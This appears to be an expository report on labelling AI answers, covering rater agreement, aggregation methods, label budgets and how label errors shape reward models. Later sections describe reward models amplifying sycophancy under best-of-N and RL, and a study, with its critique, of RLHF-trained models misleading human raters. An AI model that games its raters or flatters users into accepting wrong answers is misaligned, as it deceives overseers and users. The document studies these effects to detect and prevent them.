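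Kohli's raters were nine AI models from seven developers. They judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the majority verdict of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. Nine independent voters with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items.

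People did better on the same items. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. That estimate is probably too high for scientific answers, because the gold label came from the same group of people. If most of them misread a sentence the same way, their mistake became the gold label.

Choosing raters who seem different may not help much. In each of Kohli's three most similar pairs of models, the two models came from different developers, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Raters need to know different things. The eight chemists in ChemExplain outvoted one another's mistakes so well because each had different weak areas. Five people with no training in enzyme kinetics share that weak area, and may also find the same misleading web page.

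A project can calculate φ from a pilot in which several people judge each answer. When it reports results, it should count answers rather than votes, because a test that treats every vote as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

A majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. The Dawid–Skene method, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, weights raters by reliability without using any gold labels. It usually starts from the majority verdicts, then alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out:

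1. Treat the current verdicts as true, and calculate how often each rater approves correct answers and how often they approve wrong ones.
2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is correct.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Suppose the method has estimated that 75% of answers are correct, that Ana approves 95% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones, and that Ben and Carl each approve 90% and reject 40%. Ana rejects an answer that Ben and Carl approve. The probability that it is correct is

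$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.05 \times 0.9 \times 0.9}{0.75 \times 0.05 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \;+\; 0.25 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} \approx 0.27$$

so the method overrules the majority. Ben and Carl approve most wrong answers anyway, and their approval is weak evidence.

Dawid–Skene can work well when raters differ in skill. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a pool of 12 annotators, with three labels per item. When five annotators were experts and seven were mediocre, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7% of the true labels and majority voting recovered 85.4%. The gap was wider when annotators made more errors on one category than the other, as the pilot's raters did: Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% and majority voting 79.4%. The simulations varied the annotators' skill and the kind of error they made, but did not vary whether they made the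 same mistakes on the same items.

When most raters share a mistake, the method can give less weight to the rater who is right. Suppose four raters regularly confuse uncompetitive with noncompetitive inhibitors and a fifth, who has taken biochemistry, does not. The fifth rater disagrees with the other four on every such question. Because the method uses only the votes, it scores the fifth rater as unreliable and gives that rater's verdicts less weight on other questions too.

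*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that Dawid–Skene can choose the wrong label when two of three AI annotators tend to make the same mistakes, even if it starts with each annotator's true error rates. The method counts the agreement between those two as two separate pieces of evidence. In Kohli's experiment, it scored 70.7% on the main set, slightly below a plain majority vote. Across four sets, it closed at most about a tenth of the gap between the panel and independent voters. Weighting the models by their measured accuracy did no better, even though that required gold labels.

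An extension called GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is, which helps when raters are unsure but not when an item misleads most of them. If four out of five raters approve a wrong answer, the votes look the same as when four out of five approve a correct one, so no calculation on the votes alone can separate the two cases.

Some expert labels are therefore necessary. *VGGSounder* (2025), which labelled sounds and images in video clips, built them into its method for combining labels. It kept the labels of a trusted gold set fixed and used each annotator's errors on that set as the starting estimate of their reliability. It also treated each in-house expert as having already labelled 50 items of each kind correctly.

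That would protect the fifth rater in the enzyme example if the gold set included similar questions, but it would not reveal which unanimous approvals are wrong. At the pilot's error rates, an answer that five independent raters approve has a 96% chance of being correct. If the five always make the same mistakes, their approval is no stronger evidence than one person's, and the chance falls to 82%.

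### Correcting the total

If a project only needs to know what share of a model's answers are correct, it can estimate how often raters make each kind of mistake and correct the total, without finding the individual mistakes.

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that raters approve, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that they reject, or one minus the false positive rate. The approved answers are a mixture of correct ones and missed errors:

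$$\text{approved share} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true share} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true share})$$

Solving for the true share gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for AI judges:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{approved share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

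In the pilot, raters approved 82.5% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.4. The formula gives (0.825 + 0.4 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.4 − 1) = 0.225/0.3, or 75%, which is the actual share of correct answers.

If raters with the same error rates approve 87% of a newer model's answers, its corrected accuracy is 90%. A 4.5-point rise in approvals therefore means a 15-point rise in accuracy, so anyone looking only at approvals would badly underestimate the improvement.

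Dividing by 0.3 also magnifies errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the raters' error rates. With rates estimated from the pilot's 150 correct and 50 wrong answers, the corrected estimate is 75% plus or minus about 16 points, however many cheap labels the project collects. The experts' verdicts alone, on the same 200 answers, give 75% plus or minus 6 points.

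Adding thousands of cheap labels can make an estimate worse than using the expert labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if a model is right 75% of the time, raters would need to judge about 88% of both its correct and its wrong answers correctly before correcting their labels gave a better estimate than the expert labels alone. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough, although one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

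The correction is more useful for later batches that no expert has checked. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the raters' two error rates stay the same. That condition can fail when a project switches models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for two models can reverse their ranking. Suppose a new model is still right 75% of the time but its mistakes are more persuasive, so raters reject only 30% of them. They now approve 85% of its answers. Correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of 83%, so the model appears to have improved by eight points only because its mistakes are more persuasive.

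### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a second approach, avoids dividing by a small number. It takes the average of the cheap labels on a large sample, then adds a correction from a small sample that has both kinds of label: the average expert label minus the average cheap label. Suppose raters approve 84% of the answers in the large sample. If they approve 82.5% in the small sample and experts mark 75% of those same answers correct, the estimate of the share correct is 84 + (75 − 82.5), or 76.5%.

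A refined version gives the cheap labels less weight when they are poor predictors of the expert ones. With the best weight, it does at least as well as the expert labels alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that the benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the two kinds of label. With unlimited cheap labels, each expert label is worth

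$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

expert labels on their own. In the pilot, ρ is 0.34, so 200 expert labels become worth about 226. To make them worth 400, ρ would have to be 0.71.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that the benefit cannot exceed a factor of two when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. They wrote about AI judges but note that their analysis also covers crowdworkers. The limit will usually apply to non-specialists judging a strong model's scientific answers, because they will rarely be more accurate than the model.

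Unlike the earlier correction, this one assumes that the checked sample resembles the whole batch. A project that uses it should have experts check a new random sample from each batch.

### What labels cost

Expert labels are expensive, and their price varies a lot. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on what doctors and lawyers earn by training AI, gives figures from Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers. Its experts earn $111 an hour on average, and it advertises $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. The average AI trainer earns $31, and simple tasks pay $12 to $25. Developers presumably pay more than these rates, since Mercor needs a margin.

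Money may not be enough to hire the right people. Mercor's chief executive says demand for experts is three to four times what the company can supply. In the CNN report *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold describes experts at Mercor who consult others in their field to write a rubric, then use it to grade the model's answers.

The time per label matters as much as the hourly rate. The computer scientists who worked for Hwang and colleagues earned $31 an hour on average and took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three long reports. At that rate, the main set of 200 rankings, each done by two people, would have cost just under $10,000. Ranking the reports and also rating each quality separately took 90 minutes, or about $47 per set of three. Those 90 minutes would cost $167 at Mercor's average rate.

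Checking a single sentence is much faster. Jain's raters made about 25 judgements an hour in the first experiment, and about 15 an hour when they judged harder sentences using quotations from the AI fact-checker.

### A budget for 2,000 answers

Suppose a project has $31,000 to label 2,000 short scientific answers as correct or wrong. An expert earns $120 an hour and takes ten minutes per answer, so a verdict costs $20. A non-specialist earns $20 an hour and takes six minutes, so a verdict costs $2. One expert verdict on every answer would cost $40,000, which is $9,000 over budget.

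If the project's only goal is to measure the model's accuracy, it should spend almost all of its budget on experts. Expert verdicts on 200 random answers cost $4,000. Another $4,000 would buy a non-specialist verdict on all 2,000 answers, but at the pilot's error rates these would add only as much information as 24 more expert verdicts, which cost $480. Cheap labels are worth buying when they are accurate. If non-specialists were right 95% of the time on both correct and wrong answers, as they might be when spotting refusals, the same $4,000 would add as much information as 450 more expert verdicts.

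If the project team wants to train a model on the labels, an accurate total is not enough, because the model will learn something false from each wrong label. The team then has to decide who should judge which answers.

A common policy is to have two non-specialists judge each answer and send disagreements to an expert. This policy misses errors that both raters make. If each rater independently rejects only 20% of a certain kind of wrong answer, both will approve 64% of those answers, and no expert will see them.

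Dividing the questions by type, using the pilot's results, works better. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 answers state facts that a rater can look up, and the other 800 depend on reasoning from the field, like the enzyme question. The first group contains 200 wrong answers and the second contains 300. In the pilot, non-specialists reject 70% of the wrong answers in the first group but only 20% in the second, and approve 90% of the correct answers in both. Overall, they reject 40% of the wrong answers, as before.

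The 800 reasoning answers should go to experts in the relevant topic, and the 1,200 look-up answers to non-specialists. A first non-specialist will reject about 240 of the look-up answers, and 100 of those rejections will be mistakes. Two more non-specialists then judge the 240, and the project reverses a rejection only if both approve the answer. If their errors are independent, this restores 81 of the 100 correct answers and accepts 13 wrong ones. The second round costs $960, while sending the 240 to experts instead would cost $4,800 and prevent only about eight more mistakes.

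| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pilot on 200 other answers: two experts and one non-specialist each, with a third expert for about 36 disagreements | $9,120 |
| One expert for each of 800 reasoning answers | $16,000 |
| One non-specialist for each of 1,200 look-up answers | $2,400 |
| Two more non-specialists for each of 240 rejected answers | $960 |
| Expert checks on 100 approved look-up answers, with a second expert for about 16 rejections | $2,320 |
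| Total | $30,800 |

If each expert is right 90% of the time, the plan compares with the alternatives as follows:

| Plan | Cost | Correct labels | Wrong answers approved, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One non-specialist per answer | $4,000 | 78% | 300 |
| Majority of seven non-specialists | $28,000 | 84% | 315 |
| Divided by type, with pilot and checks | $30,800 | 91% | 103 |
| One expert per answer | $40,000 | 90% | 50 |

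Seven votes per answer cost seven times as much as one vote and let through more wrong answers. The divided plan gets slightly more labels right than one expert per answer, because of the extra votes on rejected answers, but it lets through twice as many wrong answers. If avoiding false positives matters most, it might be reasonable to spend another $9,200 on one expert per answer.

With 200 answers, the pilot would contain only about 20 wrong look-up answers and 30 wrong reasoning answers. That is enough to show that raters catch a far larger share of the look-up errors, but not to measure either rate precisely. This is a reason not to shrink the pilot, even though it takes almost a third of the money. The cost is easier to justify if the project can use the results for several batches from the same model.

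The 100 later checks test whether the pilot's results still hold. Under the plan, about 7% of approved look-up answers should be wrong. With 100 random checks, the margin of error is about five points, so the project could tell 7% from 20% but not from 10%. Halving the margin would take 400 checks and cost $6,000 more, not counting second opinions. A second expert needs to review the first one's 16 rejections because about nine of them will be mistakes. If the second expert confirms 15 or 20 errors, the project should look at what kinds of question they involve and send those kinds to experts in the next batch.

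## What labelling errors do to a model trained on them

The divided plan in the budget example got 91% of labels right but still approved 103 of the 500 wrong answers. How much wrong labels harm training depends on how many there are and whether they tend to favour one kind of wrong answer. If they do, the model learns to write more answers of that kind, whereas random mistakes mostly make training more expensive.

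### Random errors

Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time and B to A 20% of the time, a gap of 60 percentage points. Now suppose a quarter of all labels flip at random, because raters lose concentration or click the wrong button. A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 65%, and the gap falls to 30 points. In general, if each label flips with probability e,

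$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - 2e) \times \text{true gap}$$

If most raters prefer answer A to answer B and some of their labels are flipped at random, A still wins as long as the error rate is below 50%. With enough labels, a reward model will rank the answers as it would have without the flips, but their scores will be closer together.

Getting enough labels is the expensive part. The number needed to tell a preference from a tie grows with the inverse square of the gap, so random flips multiply it by about

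$$\frac{1}{(1 - 2e)^2}$$

At e = 0.25, it takes four times as many labels. In the example, about 11 labels would be enough to distinguish A's 80% from an even split, while distinguishing its 65% would take about 43. The factor is 1.6 at e = 0.1 and 25 at e = 0.4.

A project can estimate this factor from inter-rater agreement. If one answer in every pair is better and two raters' flips are independent, the raters agree with probability a = 1 − 2e(1 − e), and the factor equals 1/(2a − 1). *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) cites reports from Anthropic and NVIDIA of 60% to 70% consistency between annotators. If random flips caused all the disagreement, those projects would need 2.5 to 5 times as many labels as with perfect raters.

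A developer who knows e can also correct the training penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{label}) - e\,L(\text{reversed label})}{1 - 2e}$$

The same algebra works for a reward model. In the first section's example, the penalty was 0.31 when the model scored the rater's choice one point higher and 1.31 when it scored it one point lower. At e = 0.25, the corrected penalties are −0.19 and 1.81. If the model scores the better answer one point higher, three-quarters of the labels agree with it, so the average penalty is 0.31, the same as without flips. At e = 0.5, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

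The correction assumes that every label is equally likely to flip. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that preference data usually break this assumption, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in a public set of preference labels and trained two small reward models on the results. Swapping 10% at random lowered accuracy at picking the preferred answer by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores the models gave the two answers shrank faster, halving when 16% of labels were wrong for one model and 33% for the other. A developer who tracked only accuracy would probably not notice a problem until it was serious.

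The harm from wrong labels depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Reward models kept most of what they had learned when Wu swapped the labels on the clearest 30% of pairs, but lost nearly all of it when the swapped labels were on the closest 30%. Non-specialists labelling scientific answers will tend to make the more harmful kind of error, because a correct answer and a convincing wrong one are likely to look about equally good to them.

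The labels Wu started from were already unreliable, since the dataset's annotators had agreed with its researchers only 63% of the time. The swaps added to an unknown number of existing errors, so a model trained on a cleaner dataset might tolerate more swaps.

### Errors that point the same way

Suppose raters often see a cautious correct answer beside a confident wrong one, cannot check either, and pick the confident one 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model converts this preference into a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, in favour of the wrong answer. After 100 labels, the margin of error on the 60% is about 10 percentage points, so the developer might still suspect a tie. After 10,000 labels, it is about one percentage point, but the reward model still ranks the wrong answer higher because the extra labels reduce only the random error.

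*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) likewise notes that neural networks often tolerate a lot of random label noise, but that standard training does not remove an error that consistently pushes preferences one way. It also cites evidence that a larger dataset does not reliably stop a model from amplifying a bias.

Random and systematic errors can produce the same overall rater accuracy. The error rates in the 200-answer pilot implied that raters would choose the correct answer in 65% of pairs containing one correct and one wrong answer. If the other 35% were random errors, the project could make up for them with about 11 times as many labels. But raters would also score 65% if they were right 75% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs and 25% of the time on the rest. The reward model would then learn the wrong order on that last fifth, however many labels the project bought.

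Labels from better-informed people can reverse the ranking. If non-specialists pick the confident wrong answer 60% of the time and experts pick it 10% of the time, the correct answer gets most of the labels once experts supply more than a fifth of them on such pairs. This works only if the project knows which pairs need expert labels, and a pilot that sorts errors by type of question can also help identify them.

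Reward models give higher scores to answers that express confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models consistently scored an answer higher when it came with a high confidence rating than when the same answer came with a low one. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found the problem in five reward models, most of them close to the best available. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers to mathematics, commonsense and general-knowledge questions. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the hedge was on the correct answer, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

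A reward model can acquire a bias that no rater had. When Wu swapped half the labels at random, which left no preference to learn, the model's scores still correlated with length, at 0.39 compared with 0.16 for the original labels. A project therefore has to test its raters and its reward model separately.

Fein and colleagues removed much of the bias against hedging from reward models that had already been trained. They compared a model's internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, found the direction in which it differed, and subtracted that direction before the model computed its score. The corrected models were more accurate when the right answer was hedged. The method needs few labelled examples, but the developer has to know which bias to look for. It also worked less well on complicated biases, such as a preference for agreeing with the user.

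Fixing one bias can also create another. Developers of several recent reward models selected their training data to stop the models from favouring long answers. Fein and colleagues found that some of these models now penalize length so heavily that they prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one on school mathematics problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalizing length may also push a model towards sounding confident, because hedges add words, but it did not test this directly.

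### How selection multiplies a small bias

A reward model's mistakes matter more once a developer starts choosing answers by score. Suppose 10% of a model's answers to a question are wrong but score higher than all its other answers. A user who receives one answer at random gets one of these 10% of the time. With best-of-N sampling, the user gets one whenever at least one of the N attempts is of this kind. For best-of-16, the chance is

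$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$$

The chance of returning one of these wrong answers is 34% with 4 attempts and 99.9% with 64. If the same wrong answers always scored lowest instead, best-of-16 would return one only when all 16 attempts were wrong, which would almost never happen.

Best-of-16 can raise the error rate even if wrong answers score higher only on average. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width, and the wrong answers average one standard deviation higher. Best-of-16 then returns a wrong answer about a third of the time, more than three times as often as the model wrote one.

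Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general formula for this effect. Let g be 1 for an answer with some unwanted property and 0 for any other, and let U be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. Best-of-N changes the rate of the unwanted property by

$$N \times \text{Cov}\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. In the example above, the formula gives a rise of 71 points, from 10% to 81%. As N grows, U^(N−1) becomes tiny for all but the top-scoring answers, so they decide the result.

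Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. In the idealized version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring answers, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If 10% of answers are wrong and these score two points higher than the rest, their share rises to 45% when β is 1 and to 86% when β is 2.

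Neither method can amplify an error that the model never makes. If a model never writes that an uncompetitive inhibitor leaves Km unchanged, it will not learn to write this from a reward model that scores that claim highly. The risk is greatest on questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for the effect in public reward models. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. On those questions, best-of-N made the model agree with the user's mistake more often as N grew, while on the others it made the model agree less often.

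The proof also shows that if raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, a reward model that fits their choices will too. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this preference may arise partly because raters share the user's misconception. They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, as on Chatbot Arena. Nobody has tested the conjecture, but it is a reason not to collect scientific labels from the people who asked the questions.

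### Testing raters before and after training

Wen and colleagues measured how reinforcement learning affects people's judgments of a model's answers. They trained a small language model and asked raters to judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which version had written each one. On questions about a long passage, 35 raters had three minutes for each answer. On programming problems, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code.

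The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from people's judgements of whether individual answers were correct, and the other from about 39,000 preference labels from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because their raters mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

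| | Reading, correctness judgements | Reading, preference labels | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All verdicts that were mistaken, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All verdicts that were mistaken, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

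In all three cases, raters approved more of the model's answers after its training, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. The false positive rate rose by 18 to 24 points. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions were hard does not explain the rise. Raters spent about the same time on each answer as before, or slightly more.

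In a further test, the researchers rewarded the model only for answers that matched the gold label. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused most of the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### What the critique found

While trying to build on this experiment, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the training program cut them off at fewer than 500. The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to answer each question. In 86% to 88% of cases it was not, so the model being trained could usually only guess.

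The reward models received even less information, since their input included the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but could not check it against the passage. In programming, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues first ran the original code for the version trained on preference labels. The reward score rose while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found, and the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model that could read texts of that length, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original.

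To separate the effects of these changes, they kept the newer model and cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the failure to learn. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the fall in the original result seems to have depended on other details of the setup.

In their critique, Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three models and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often raters would accept the corrected model's wrong answers. A model that is right 72% of the time could still make mistakes that are harder to spot. Chandna and colleagues also report the original team's reply that the limited information was deliberate, because human evaluators often cannot check everything either. The original paper did not mention this choice.

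Raters accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, and Chandna and colleagues do not dispute those measurements. But their critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces an effect of this size. A developer who gives the reward model what it needs to recognize a correct answer may get a more accurate model instead. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' reactions.

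The flawed reward model, which has not seen the passage, happens to be in much the same position as a rater who has never studied enzymes, since both can judge only whether an argument sounds right. The analogy does not extend to the model being trained, because in the experiment that model usually lacked the passage too, while a current model often knows the biochemistry. Neither team ran the more relevant experiment, which would train a knowledgeable model on the choices of raters who lack its knowledge, then measure both accuracy and the false positive rate.

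### Weak labels and correct ones

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, used small language models as unreliable raters for larger ones. They first trained each larger model on imperfect example answers to tasks in mathematics, database programming or following instructions. The larger models became more accurate than the examples but also copied some of the examples' errors. They then trained the larger models further with direct preference optimization (DPO), using the small models' choices between pairs of answers.

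These choices produced little or no improvement, and sometimes made the larger models worse. On the mathematics problems, DPO worked well when the labels were always correct. When the labels were unreliable, the researchers had to keep the model close to its starting point so that it didn't learn the labellers' mistakes, but this also prevented it from correcting its own.

They got better results by using the same weak labels to revise the training examples, rather than training the model on the choices. The labeller compared a new answer by the model with the existing example. If the labeller preferred the new answer, it replaced the example, and they retrained the model from scratch on the revised set. With this method, a bad label can put one poor example into the training data, but it doesn't keep pushing the model towards whatever the labeller likes.

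The experiment gave a similar result with human raters. Workers had up to a minute to compare two answers to an everyday instruction, and replacing examples improved the model more than DPO did. But the pattern looked more like the simulations with reliable labels, probably because everyday answers are easy to compare even in a hurry, so scientific answers would be a harder test.

### Expert labels as training data

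The best test of expert labels would be to train one reward model on experts' choices and another on non-specialists' choices about the same scientific answers. A general version of this test could use MultiPref, a public dataset with labels from both experts and crowdworkers for each pair of answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref for a different purpose, treating agreement between annotators as a sign of how strong a preference was. Its reward model matched the ordinary method on a standard benchmark with about 30% fewer pairs. A project that collects several labels per pair should therefore keep them all instead of recording only the winner.

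The largest recent study of scientists' judgements as training data concerns research ideas rather than answers. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own recent papers. The researchers turned the ratings into pairs and trained reward models on them. The table shows how often each model picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated higher.

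| What scientists rated | Trained on biologists' ratings | Trained on social scientists' ratings | Best public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 69% | 64% | 49% |
| Feasibility | 62% | 62% | 53% |
| Probability of being true | 67% | 67% | 55% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the public model, trained on general preferences, was almost useless here. For comparison, Bao and colleagues found that two reviewers of the same conference submissions agreed 61% of the time on which submission was better.

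Part of the advantage must come from training on the same task as the test, which would help even with non-expert raters. The study had no group of non-specialists, so how much the expertise added is unknown. The ratings also don't measure whether a hypothesis is true. Scientists gave higher probabilities to hypotheses that resembled their own, and a reward model trained on their ratings may learn that preference too. Expert labels can be systematically biased, especially if all the experts come from one school of thought.

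Zhao and colleagues compared AI judges' choices with researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions in SciArena. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, picked the answer the researcher preferred 65.1% of the time. Even a perfect judge would score below 100% because researchers disagree with one another, and newer models may do better than o3. Still, a developer who replaced researchers with such a judge would be training a model on many preferences that the researchers did not share.

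*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, so only the highest-quality labels can improve them. If that holds for a project's questions, training its reward model on more non-expert labels could make the model worse. The project can check this by having the raters and the model judge the same gold-labelled pairs.

### Warning signs in a trained model

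The clearest sign of trouble is that approval rises while accuracy on gold labels stays flat. To check for this, a project needs to test the model on the same kinds of questions before and after training, with both blind raters and experts. With 200 gold-labelled answers from each version and accuracy around 75%, the margin of error on the change is about 8 percentage points. A test of that size could miss a modest improvement, so the project should use more answers if the decision is important.

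A rising reward score is not good evidence that a model's answers are improving. In Wu's experiment, every reward model's scores rose as the number of attempts grew from 1 to 64, including those of the model trained with half the labels swapped. But when the reward model trained on the original labels scored the answers that model selected, they were no better than answers picked at random.

Other signs are cheaper to check:

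- **Raters accept more of the wrong answers.** The project can compare the false positive rate before and after training, using questions that both versions get wrong.
- **Accuracy falls as selection gets stronger.** On gold-labelled questions, best-of-16 should be right more often than a single attempt. If it is right less often, the reward model prefers some kind of wrong answer.
- **The reward model prefers correct answers less often than popular ones.** The benchmark by Frick, Li and colleagues, in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, tests these separately, with about 16,000 human preferences and about 82,000 answers whose correctness a program can check. A project can do the same on its own questions.
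- **Wording changes the score.** The project can add a hedge to a correct answer, or remove one from a wrong answer, and see whether the reward model reverses its choice.
- **The model agrees with a mistake in the question.** Experts can write pairs of questions that differ only in whether the user suggests a wrong answer.
- **The answers become strangely uniform.** If nearly every multiple-choice answer is the same letter, the model has probably stopped using the question, and the cause may be a bug in the training code.

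A model's growing confidence is a more ambiguous sign of labelling errors, because overconfidence can appear even when every label is correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explains that rewarding a model only for being right can also make its stated confidence less reliable, since a wild guess is penalised no more than an admission of uncertainty. The paper proposes having the model state a probability and rewarding it for both accuracy and how well that probability matches the outcome.

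When several signs appear together, the developer should first check that the model and the reward model both receive the full question and any source text. Chandna and colleagues discovered the shortened passages when they examined the code carefully after seeing the same-letter answers. If the inputs are complete, experts should read the highest-scoring wrong answers and sort them by type, because further training will make those answers more common.
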